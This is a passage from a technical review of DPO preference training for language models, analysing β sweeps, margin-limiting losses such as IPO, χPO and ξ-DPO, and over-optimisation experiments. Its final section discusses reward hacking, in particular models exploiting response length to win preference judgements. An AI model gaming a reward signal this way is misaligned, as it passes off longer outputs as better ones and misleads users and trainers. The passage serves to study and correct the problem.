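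The gap is largest where its derivative with respect to β is zero. Writing v for β/ε − 1, this condition becomes log v = 1 + 1/v, which has the solution v ≈ 3.59, or β ≈ 4.6ε. At that point the gap is about 0.28/ε and the margin is only 1.28. Raising β above this value keeps the model closer to the reference model, as in the textbook account, but so does lowering β below it.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

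Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, with about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. The runs lasted six epochs and used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a fixed peak learning rate, so only β varied between runs. The table compares the formula at ε = 0.0006 with measurements on held-out data. KL divergence is in nats per token.

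| β | Gap from the formula | Mean measured gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The model moved furthest at β between 0.0025 and 0.003. The mean margin was only about 0.4 at β = 0.0025, where the KL divergence was one nat per token, but it was 3.7 at β = 0.3, where the model had hardly moved. A large margin therefore indicates a large change in the model only if β is held fixed.

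The threshold model gets the shape right, but this is weaker support than it seems. Kruzhilov estimated ε from the location of the peak and from the curve of mean gaps, and the estimates agree to within about 6%. Both come from the same sweep, so their agreement shows consistency but doesn't confirm a prediction. The formula also overstates the gap near the peak by a factor of three. Kruzhilov expects a mismatch in height because the formula describes one pair, while the measurement averages over many different ones. Training also still moved the model in the dead zone, where the KL divergence at β = 0.001 was larger than the 0.29 he measured at β = 0.02.

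A fixed training budget would also produce a peak, even with no tolerance. In the equation for m, the gap is largest at the β that brings the margin to exactly 2 by the end of training. With a starting g of about 250 and a total H of 0.91, that β is about 0.012 and the gap is 164 nats. The predicted gap is close to the measured 152, but the predicted β is about four times too high. The equation does better at small β, predicting gaps of 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28. The models with the smallest β may have stayed near the reference model only because their training was slow and ended too early, so the sweep does not establish why the peak occurs.

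The effect also depends heavily on the optimiser. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam rescales each step in a way that cancels a factor of β in every gradient, unless the gradients are so small that a tiny constant in the rescaling outweighs them. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, this happens at a β of around 0.0000007 in one setup and 0.00001 in another. In his AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models with a β of 0.000001 or less stayed close to the reference model, while the model with a β of 0.001 clearly learned. Common values of 0.01 to 0.2 are at least roughly a thousand times larger than these thresholds, so the textbook direction should usually hold with AdamW.

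### Equal losses can hide different models

Since the loss depends only on the margin, two runs can have the same loss curve and end with very different models. Under SGD, halving β and doubling the learning rate leaves their product unchanged, and the runs then tend to settle at the same margin. The run with the smaller β needs twice the gap to reach that margin.

Kruzhilov trained such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. From the end of the first epoch, their validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other. After six epochs, the KL divergence was 0.81 nats per token in the first run and 0.28 in the second, and the first model's win rate on a standard chat test was about 14 percentage points lower. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed tenfold in KL divergence. On HH-RLHF,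 the losses of two such runs matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03.

Someone who picks β by the lowest validation loss could therefore choose the worse model without knowing it. Measuring the KL divergence on sampled responses would reveal the difference, but it requires the sampling that DPO otherwise avoids.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and shifting it so that it starts at zero:

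$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

The gradient weight becomes σ(−βΔ), which starts at one half for every β. In the threshold model, the gap reached is then a constant divided by β, with no dead zone and no peak. The optimum is the same as DPO's, so it is still infinite for unanimous labels. In eight paired runs with matched learning rates, the change made no statistically significant difference to any benchmark score. As β approaches zero, the new loss becomes −Δ/2, whose gradient is the same at every gap, and the run at this limit was the least stable.

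Differences in gradient size also complicate comparisons between DPO and IPO. At a gap of zero, the IPO loss has a slope of −1/τ, or −10 at τ = 0.1, while the DPO loss has a slope of −0.05 at β = 0.1. With SGD at the same learning rate, IPO's first step is therefore 200 times as large, so switching only the loss also changes the pace of training. Adam and gradient clipping remove much of this difference.

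### Seeds, abrupt changes and path dependence

Pollanen reports that the outcome of training doesn't always vary smoothly with the settings. He trained three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run took 200 steps, with four pairs per step. He scored the models on 14 fixed probes by measuring how much more probability per token each model gave to the correct answer than to a wrong one.

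Mistral's average on the three logic probes changed sign several times:

| β | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic score | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.44 |

The step-to-step fluctuation of the DPO margin during training also dropped by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition. Qwen's scores changed gradually over the same range, and LLaMA's logic score stayed negative throughout.

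The table comes from a single random seed, so much of the variation could be noise. At β = 0.006, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13 across five seeds, which is about as large as several of the jumps in the table. In a separate test at β = 0.01, the logic score averaged +0.29 across five seeds, compared with +0.04 in the sweep. The two sycophancy probes, which test whether a model resists false claims, averaged −0.75, compared with +1.25 in the sweep. The aggregate logic score also combines very different results, with its three probes scoring −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62 at β = 0.01.

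The case for abrupt transitions is therefore weak. There is still a strong case for repeating runs, because with one run per value of β, chance could decide which value looks best. The effect of chance depends on the model. At β = 0.006, the variance of the logic score was 27 times smaller in LLaMA than in Mistral.

Choosing β by the DPO margin doesn't help. Across the 13 values of β, the correlation between margin and logic score was −0.91 in LLaMA, so higher margins tended to go with worse logic scores. In Mistral the correlation was +0.27. Pollanen also warns that benchmarks can hide damage, because Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at β = 0.02, where he describes the logic score as strongly negative. But the score in his results is −0.02, which is almost zero and better than at most other values of β.

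He also tested whether the order of training matters. Some Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and others trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at β = 0.01. The second group averaged −0.12 on logic, against +0.29 for the first, and the difference had the same sign for all five seeds. Pollanen concludes that exposure to a higher β does lasting harm. However, the second group also trained for twice as long, and he did not include a group that spent all 400 steps at β = 0.01. The drop could therefore be ordinary over-optimisation from longer training.

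The learning rate mattered less in the one test that isolated it. Pollanen trained LLaMA at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0002, each with three values of β, and the model's logic score was negative in all nine runs. This shows only that higher learning rates did not turn an already negative score positive.

Published settings are hard to compare one at a time. Pollanen's main learning rate, 0.00005, is 100 times the 0.0000005 that Kruzhilov used with AdamW on UltraFeedback. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. But Pollanen trained on 800 pairs, while Kruzhilov made six passes over about 61,000. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so each weight could move at most about 0.01 in total in Pollanen's short runs and about 0.006 in Kruzhilov's long ones. The two recipes may therefore move the weights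 by similar amounts, but Kruzhilov's uses many more examples to shape that movement.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that DPO stops too early on the pairs that most need correcting. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred response, so that the log-ratio gap is δ_θ − δ_ref. DPO rewards an increase in δ_θ relative to δ_ref, even if δ_θ remains negative and the model still assigns the dispreferred response a higher probability.

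Suppose the reference model gives a pair δ_ref = −30, and β = 0.1. Training would then proceed as follows.

| δ_θ | Gap | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50β |
| −10 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12β |
| 0 | 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.05β |
| +10 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.02β |

At a margin of 2, the loss has fallen by more than 80%, but the model still gives the dispreferred response about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one. When the two become equally likely, the loss has fallen by 93% and the gradient weight is less than a tenth of its starting value.

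Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe this as a ranking loss with a negative target. As β goes to infinity, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

$$\max(0,\ \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\theta)$$

In this limit, the loss on the example falls to zero as soon as δ_θ rises above −30. At ordinary values of β, the loss becomes small, though not zero, while the ranking is still wrong.

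Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF model ranks every preferred response above its rival. The example doesn't support this. If 80% of people prefer y_w, the optimal gap is 13.9 nats, as calculated earlier. The optimal RLHF model then has a δ of −16.1, so it also ranks the pair wrongly, because the KL penalty holds it close to a bad reference model. DPO trained on many labels with the same 80% split has the same optimum, and the derivation of that optimum doesn't depend on the sign of δ. With a single label, DPO would keep raising δ past −16.1 and eventually rank the pair correctly, which RLHF with the true reward would not.

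The practical problem is that pairs with a very negative δ_ref are slow to correct, because their gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. Yang and colleagues attribute the slowness to a small gradient on these pairs, but every pair starts with the same weight of β/2. In the equation for training time, a pair that starts at δ_ref = −30 needs a margin of 3 to reach a tie, while a pair that starts at −100 needs a margin of 10 and takes about a thousand times as long. With SGD at the same learning rate, lowering β to 0.01 would make the second pair about 80 times faster to correct but the first about three times slower, so no single β suits both.

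However, even a good reference model can give a negative δ_ref, because longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. If the log-probability averages −1 nat per token in both responses, a preferred response of 130 tokens and a dispreferred one of 100 have δ_ref = −30, even though they are equally likely per token. This is one reason to use length normalisation, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, does this and requires the preferred response's normalised score to exceed the dispreferred one's by a fixed amount.

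### Moving the target

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from the margin so that the model has to raise δ further:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the correction. The formula as written is hard to use with long responses. A response with a log-probability of −100 contributes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, and one at −130 contributes about 10¹³ times more, so no single γ could suit both. A working implementation has to rescale these probabilities.

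Their second method, E-CPOC, avoids the problem by working with log-probabilities. It shifts the target by approximately

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ c - \delta_{\text{ref}})$$

where c is the smallest acceptable value of δ. With c = 1 in the example, the shift is 3.1, and the pair starts with a weight of 0.96β instead of 0.5β. When the two responses become equally likely, the weight is still about 0.52β. A pair with δ_ref = +30 gets practically no shift and trains as under DPO.

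Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when trained with CPO, and 28.9% when trained with DPO. Its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, were 26.6% with CPO and 25.1% with DPO. These gains are modest, and they don't show that wrongly ranked pairs were the cause, since a larger target changes the training of every pair.

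Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, argue that DPO also gives too much weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Once δ_θ for the pair above has risen from −30 to −10, the model still ranks the pair wrongly, and its weight at β = 0.1 is 0.12β. A pair that has gone from +30 to +35 was ranked correctly from the start but has a weight of 0.38β, about three times as much.

AMaPO builds on SimPO but replaces its fixed lead with one that changes during training. Let r be β times the difference between the two length-normalised log-probabilities, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of r in the current batch. The required lead, before a further exponential scaling, is

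$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu\Big)$$

With μ = 0.5 and s = 1, a wrongly ranked pair at r = −1 gets a lead of 0.75, which raises its gradient weight from 0.73β to 0.85β. A pair above the batch average gets no extra lead but still contributes the ordinary gradient. Deng and colleagues report higher ranking accuracy and better benchmark results than existing methods. The formula has a weakness when μ is negative, as it would be if the model ranked most of a batch wrongly, because the signs reverse and the extra lead goes to pairs above the average instead of those below it.

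Both proposals train the model harder on pairs whose labels contradict its ranking, and some of those labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' method, which did best on flipped labels, trains the model less hard on those pairs. Such a pair may need more training or none, and which it needs can't be determined from the model's probabilities alone.

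## Whether limiting the margin stops the loss of quality

If DPO damages models because its loss sets no upper limit on the margin, a loss with a limit should prevent the damage. Researchers have trained language models with several such losses, and some of these models lose less quality than models trained with DPO. But the losses also differ from DPO's in other ways, and a model can change a great deal while every margin stays small.

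### Three losses on the same summaries

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with IPO and SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on the task, they trained the models for one epoch on the 92,000 preference pairs, using seven values of β for each model size and loss, or 63 combinations. Each model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

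With m for the margin, the three losses are

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m)\qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m)\qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2$$

This version of IPO aims at a margin of 1, as the original loss does when τ = β/2. The table shows how hard each loss pushes a pair towards a larger margin, as a percentage of the push at the start of training.

| Margin | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
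| 0.5 | 76% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 100% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 0% | −50% |

Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Runs with a small β, which constrains the model only loosely, did best after about a quarter of the epoch and then got worse. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. The win rate in these runs therefore peaked soon after warmup ended, although the timing of the peak is only approximate because each run had just four intermediate checkpoints.

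At the same β, IPO moved the model less than DPO did and caused less over-optimisation, while SLiC performed much like DPO. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones under the same settings and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline under IPO.

SLiC's result counts against the first explanation. Its loss stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 1, the same value that IPO aims for, yet SLiC's models declined like DPO's. IPO's advantage must then come from something other than merely having a limit. It could come from IPO's push weakening from the first step, or from IPO pulling back pairs that overshoot. The optimiser may also have weakened SLiC's limit. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which rescales its steps much as Adam does, so the pairs still below the limit can keep the model moving at nearly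 full speed after most pairs have stopped contributing.

A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 4.4. The rise and fall is more trustworthy than any small difference between losses because it appears across many runs. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but they ran only DPO and SLiC there, so their evidence about IPO comes from one task and one family of models.

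### A small margin can hide a large change

A margin of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a gap of 100 nats averages half a nat per token. The limit therefore becomes looser as β falls, and models deteriorate most when β is low.

With a small β, a run may never reach the limit. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the model that moved furthest had a mean margin of only about 0.4. A limit of 1 would not have prevented most of that movement, unless a few pairs with very large margins caused it. His model and optimiser were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

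SimPO subtracts a target γ from its length-normalised margin before applying DPO's sigmoid, so the margin still has no upper limit. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train Pythia-2.8B with three values of γ on two kinds of data. In "low-gap" data the two responses in a pair have similar rewards, and in "high-gap" data the rewards are further apart. Dividing γ by β gives the lead, in nats per token, that the preferred response needs to reach the target.

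| Data | β | γ | Lead at the target | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| High-gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that low-gap data are more sensitive to γ. But they also used a β five times larger on the high-gap data, so the same γ required a change only a fifth as large. The only collapse occurred when the required lead was 3 nats per token, which is a factor of 20 in the probability of a typical token. A γ of 6 did no harm where it required a lead of 0.6 nats. The kind of data may still matter, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the size of the change.

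### Does IPO move better, or only less?

IPO may have done well in the 2024 study because it produces a better model at a given distance from the reference model, or only because it stays closer to the reference model. If it only stays closer, DPO with a larger β or fewer training steps would do just as well.

Rafailov and colleagues described the relation between distance and quality with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

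$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is now the win rate, α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient in the DPO loss. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero. It returns to zero when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall with distance, but not the logarithm in particular. The formula also gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, where the reference model would win some comparisons, so it needs an added constant to describe the very start of training.

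If DPO and IPO followed the same curve, IPO's only advantage would be that it stops earlier. If IPO's curve were higher, IPO would give better quality for the same movement away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues base their conclusion about IPO on runs with equal β, which can't distinguish these cases. The results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model can't either. Under IPO it stayed closer to the reference model and hardly declined, as one would expect in both cases.

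IPO may do more than stop early. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M experiment, IPO lowered the preferred responses' log-probability far less than DPO did in a run that reached almost the same log-ratio gap. However, that comparison holds the gap fixed instead of the KL divergence, and it measures log-probabilities, not the quality of the model's own answers.

### χPO's summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO, their variant of DPO with a stronger penalty on rising probabilities, on the same summarisation task. They trained a Pythia-1B model for one, two or four epochs at two values of β, with three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the final models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors.

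| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

After one epoch at β = 0.05, DPO and χPO performed equally well within the error. By the fourth epoch, DPO had lost 18 points and χPO 8.5, so χPO roughly halved the decline but didn't stop it. At β = 0.005, DPO lost almost every comparison, while χPO still won about half.

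Huang and colleagues also followed the models through two epochs of training. DPO peaked after about half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, and then declined. χPO improved steadily and levelled off in the second epoch. It also stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β.

The formula for χPO helps to explain why β matters so much less to it. Suppose training reaches a margin of 2 purely by making the preferred response more likely. Under DPO, the response's log-probability must rise by 2/β, which is 40 nats at β = 0.05 and 400 nats at β = 0.005. Under χPO, its probability ratio z must satisfy

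$$z+\log z-1=\frac{2}{\beta}$$

which gives a rise of only 3.6 nats at β = 0.05 and 6.0 nats at β = 0.005. The margin is the same under both methods, but χPO needs far less movement to produce it. This advantage disappears if the margin grows because the dispreferred response becomes less likely, since χPO then behaves like DPO.

χPO also changes the balance between the two responses. Its push on a response's log-probability is proportional to 1 + z, so the ratio between raising the preferred response and lowering the other is

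$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=\frac{1+z_w}{1+z_l}$$

When the preferred response is three times as likely as under the reference model and the other response is half as likely, the ratio is about 2.7, compared with 1 under DPO. By Yuan and colleagues' analysis, this should help keep the preferred response from losing probability. The change in balance is therefore another possible reason for χPO's result, besides the smaller movement and the clipped margin.

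According to the theory, a smaller β should make over-optimisation worse, but after four epochs χPO scored 3.6 points higher at β = 0.005 than at 0.05. That difference is about two standard errors, so it may be chance.

Huang and colleagues did little tuning of the DPO baseline. They gave both methods the same learning rate and tried no β above 0.05, which they consider standard for this task, though the original DPO paper used a value ten times larger. Since χPO stays closer to the reference model at a given β, a fairer comparison would give DPO a larger β. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates long training and a small β better than DPO does, but much weaker evidence that χPO can produce a better model when both are well tuned.

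### IPO on chat benchmarks

More recently, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, and Fan and colleagues compared many preference losses, including DPO and IPO, on larger chat models. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3 twice, once on pairs chosen by a weaker reward model and once on pairs chosen by a stronger one.

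| Study | Model | Before training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, weaker reward model | 24.0% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, stronger reward model | 24.0% | 51.9% | 40.6% |
| Fan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 19.0% | 20.3% | 22.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 28.2% | 46.8% | 38.3% |
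| Sun and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 21.3% | 22.5% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 50.2% | 67.8% | 61.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.2% | 32.3% | 25.1% |

IPO was 4 to 11 points behind DPO in six of the eight comparisons and slightly ahead on Mistral in both studies. On Arena-Hard, Sun and colleagues found IPO 0.8 to 10.6 points behind on all four models. The two studies share three of their base models and use similar training data, so the eight comparisons are not fully independent.

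DPO improved every model in the table, so with these settings there was no collapse for a limit on the margin to prevent. The results instead show whether a finite target improves a training recipe that already works, and IPO's mostly did not.

Fan and colleagues tuned the baselines, but over only a few values: β of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, and τ of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for IPO. In the original IPO loss, those τ values set target gaps of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. DPO at a margin of only 1 has a gap of 10 to 100 nats over its range of β. Three of the four IPO settings therefore targeted a much smaller change than DPO normally produces, and none set a target between 5 and 50 nats. IPO may have lost because it changed the models too little.

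### A target that stops without pulling back

Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, also has a finite target. Let x and y be the average negative log-probability per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The method measures the lead of the preferred response as a ratio,

$$q=\frac{y-x}{x+y}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Training minimises the squared distance from q to a target ξ for pairs below the target, and has almost no effect on pairs above it. Fan and colleagues set ξ from the starting model, at the 95th percentile of q for pairs chosen by a strong reward model and at the 99.9th for pairs chosen by a weaker one.

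On the four training sets in the table above, ξ-DPO scored 47.1%, 57.5%, 33.2% and 75.4%. That is 1.9 to 3.3 points better than SimPO, which was tuned by searching 24 combinations of β and γ. The gain can't be attributed to the limit alone, because ξ-DPO also replaces SimPO's margin with a ratio and its logistic loss with a squared one. AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant that adapts the target but sets no limit, came within two points of ξ-DPO on all four sets and beat it on one.

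Fan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 with the stronger reward model's pairs are more informative about limits.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% |
| Almost no gradient above the target | 57.5% |
| No gradient above the target | 57.2% |
| Pairs above the target pulled back | 21.7% |
| Target moved to the 99.9th percentile | 19.2% |

Making ξ-DPO pull pairs back to the target, as IPO does, left the model worse than before training. Fan and colleagues explain that the pull makes preferred responses less likely and dispreferred ones more likely. This can't be a general flaw of two-sided targets, since IPO scored 40.6% with the same model and data. In the 2024 study, IPO also did better than SLiC, which has no pull. The harm probably depends on combining the pull with ξ-DPO's ratio or with the lack of a reference model.

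The last row is the clearest evidence in these papers that a finite limit doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With the higher target, the model began to repeat itself and fell below its starting score. The usual target for these data, ξ = 0.35, requires the dispreferred response's average negative log-probability to be about twice the preferred one's. The higher target, the 99.9th percentile, is somewhere between 0.64 and 0.92, which requires a ratio between 4.6 and 24. A limit helps only if it is low enough, and the right level depends on the data. The same Llama-3 model reached its 47.1% with a target of 0.90 on the weaker reward model's pairs.

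Bounding the ratio also leaves the responses' absolute likelihoods unconstrained. If x and y both double, q is unchanged, even though both responses may have become far less likely. ξ-DPO's loss has no reference model to limit this drift.

### Pushing harder on pairs with large margins

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, tests nearly the opposite idea. It gives each pair its own target γ_i, in the loss −log σ(m − γ_i), and sets higher targets for pairs that already have large margins. The targets come from minimising

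$$-\log\sigma(m-\gamma_i)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

over each batch, where p is the set of targets rescaled to sum to one and p₀ is the uniform distribution. The first term alone would lower every target without end. It has the least effect on pairs with large margins, where the loss is nearly flat, so these pairs keep higher targets. The second term stops the targets from spreading too far apart.

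At a margin of 5, raising the target from 0 to 1 increases the gradient weight from 0.007 to 0.018, so training pushes the margin up harder. γ-PO sets no upper limit on the margin and adds pressure on the pairs that a limit would leave alone. If ever-growing margins were the main problem, γ-PO should do worse than the methods it modifies. The table gives averages over AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction, and Arena-Hard.

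| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 35.2 | 19.9 | 58.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 40.7 | 19.9 | 64.6 | 39.5 |
| DPO with γ-PO | 42.0 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 45.7 |
| SimPO | 44.1 | 26.9 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| SimPO with γ-PO | 47.1 | 29.0 | 66.6 | 46.0 |

γ-PO improved both methods on every model. Part of the gain may come from the other end of the scale, because γ-PO also lowers the targets for ambiguous pairs, whose labels are the least reliable. With 10% or 20% of the labels flipped on Mistral, it raised SimPO's average by about 1.5 points. The results therefore don't show that pushing large margins further is useful, but they do show that a method can add such pressure and still improve on DPO.

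Sun and colleagues also report results for a method they call rDPO, but the formula they print is the label-smoothing loss, which has a finite optimum. If they trained with that formula, the finite optimum helped DPO on three of the four models, by up to 4.7 points on Qwen, and made almost no difference on Gemma. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' experiment, in which label smoothing did worse than DPO on flipped labels. But γ-PO without any limit did at least as well as rDPO on all four models.

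### An experiment that would settle the point

None of these comparisons changes only the upper limit. A direct test would keep DPO's loss but set a pair's gradient to zero whenever its log-ratio gap exceeds a cap. Setting the cap in nats would keep it from loosening as β falls. The test could compare caps of, say, 10, 30 and 100 nats with no cap, using the same data, β, learning rate and seeds.

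The models would need frequent checks early in training, since the loosely constrained runs in the 2024 study peaked within about 180 updates. Each check should record the KL divergence on sampled responses, an independent measure of quality and the share of pairs that have reached the cap. If quality starts to fall when almost no pairs have reached the cap, the cap can't prevent the start of the decline. If capped and uncapped models are equally good at equal KL divergence, the cap is only a way of stopping training early. If the capped models are better in that comparison, that would support the first explanation.

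Uncapped DPO should also be tuned properly over β and stopping time, including values of β well above 0.05. The evaluation has to be larger than in the 2024 study, because detecting a 3-point difference between two win rates near 50%, at two standard errors, takes about 2,200 prompts per model if the two samples are independent.

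## Whether the decline is reward hacking

Papers on DPO use the terms over-optimisation and reward hacking for at least three different faults. The model may overfit by learning chance patterns in the recorded labels, or it may drift towards responses that the data never covered. The third fault, and the only one that is reward hacking in the strict sense, is that the model may exploit a feature, such as length, that often accompanies preferred answers without making them better.

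An overfitting model should get worse at ranking new pairs from the same source while it keeps improving on its training pairs. Overfitting should also increase with repetition. But in the 2024 study of over-optimisation by Rafailov and colleagues, loosely constrained models began to decline about a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before they had seen any pair twice. Repetition can't explain that early decline, although a model can still learn from a wrong label it sees once.

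If the decline is due to drift, a growing share of outputs should be unlike anything in the data, with no single feature accounting for them. Showing that it is reward hacking requires identifying the feature being exploited. Preferred responses should have more of that feature than dispreferred ones, the trained model's outputs should have more still, and quality should stop improving as the feature increases. The best test is to remove the incentive for the feature and see whether the decline disappears.

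### Drift under an exact objective

Drift is easier to study when true quality is known. In *Generalists vs. Specialists*, Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B on artificial tasks modelled on protein design. A formula scores each string of tokens from 0 to 1 by how well it matches a set of required patterns, and rejects as infeasible any string that breaks the rules about which tokens may follow which. In each round, the model trained for one epoch and proposed new strings, and the formula scored 2,000 of them.

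Under DPO, the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred strings kept falling, and the share of infeasible strings rose over the rounds. Some runs ended early because the model no longer produced enough distinct strings. Models trained with a supervised loss also produced more infeasible strings at first, but they recovered.

Since the scores were exact, neither noisy labels nor a biased judge can explain the difference. Chen and colleagues infer from the two trends that DPO likely moved some probability to infeasible strings, but they did not trace this directly.

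### Length as a test case

Length is the best-studied feature that DPO-trained models may exploit. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH-RLHF dialogues and the Reddit summaries. Preferred responses in these data are only slightly longer than dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them longer.

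To remove the incentive, Park and colleagues subtracted α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation then follows DPO's and gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where m is the usual margin and |y| is the length in tokens. At α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.38β instead of 0.5β. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62β. The model thus learns less from pairs in which length could explain the choice. The margin still has no upper limit.

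They tracked training with both losses for two epochs on the dialogues at β = 0.1. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training. After that, only length and KL divergence kept growing. With the penalty, length grew little and the win rate rose throughout. The final penalised model beat the ordinary one with less than 40% of its KL divergence and answers about half as long.

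This is what we would expect if the model was exploiting length. It is also evidence against the missing upper limit as the cause of the stall, since neither loss had one. But the stated α for this run is 0.1, ten times the largest value in the paper's other dialogue experiments. At that strength, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 5 to the margin, so the pair starts with almost no gradient. Unless the figure is a misprint, the penalised model learned mostly from pairs whose preferred response was shorter than the rejected one or about as long. The two runs therefore differed in which pairs they learned from, as well as in their incentive for length.

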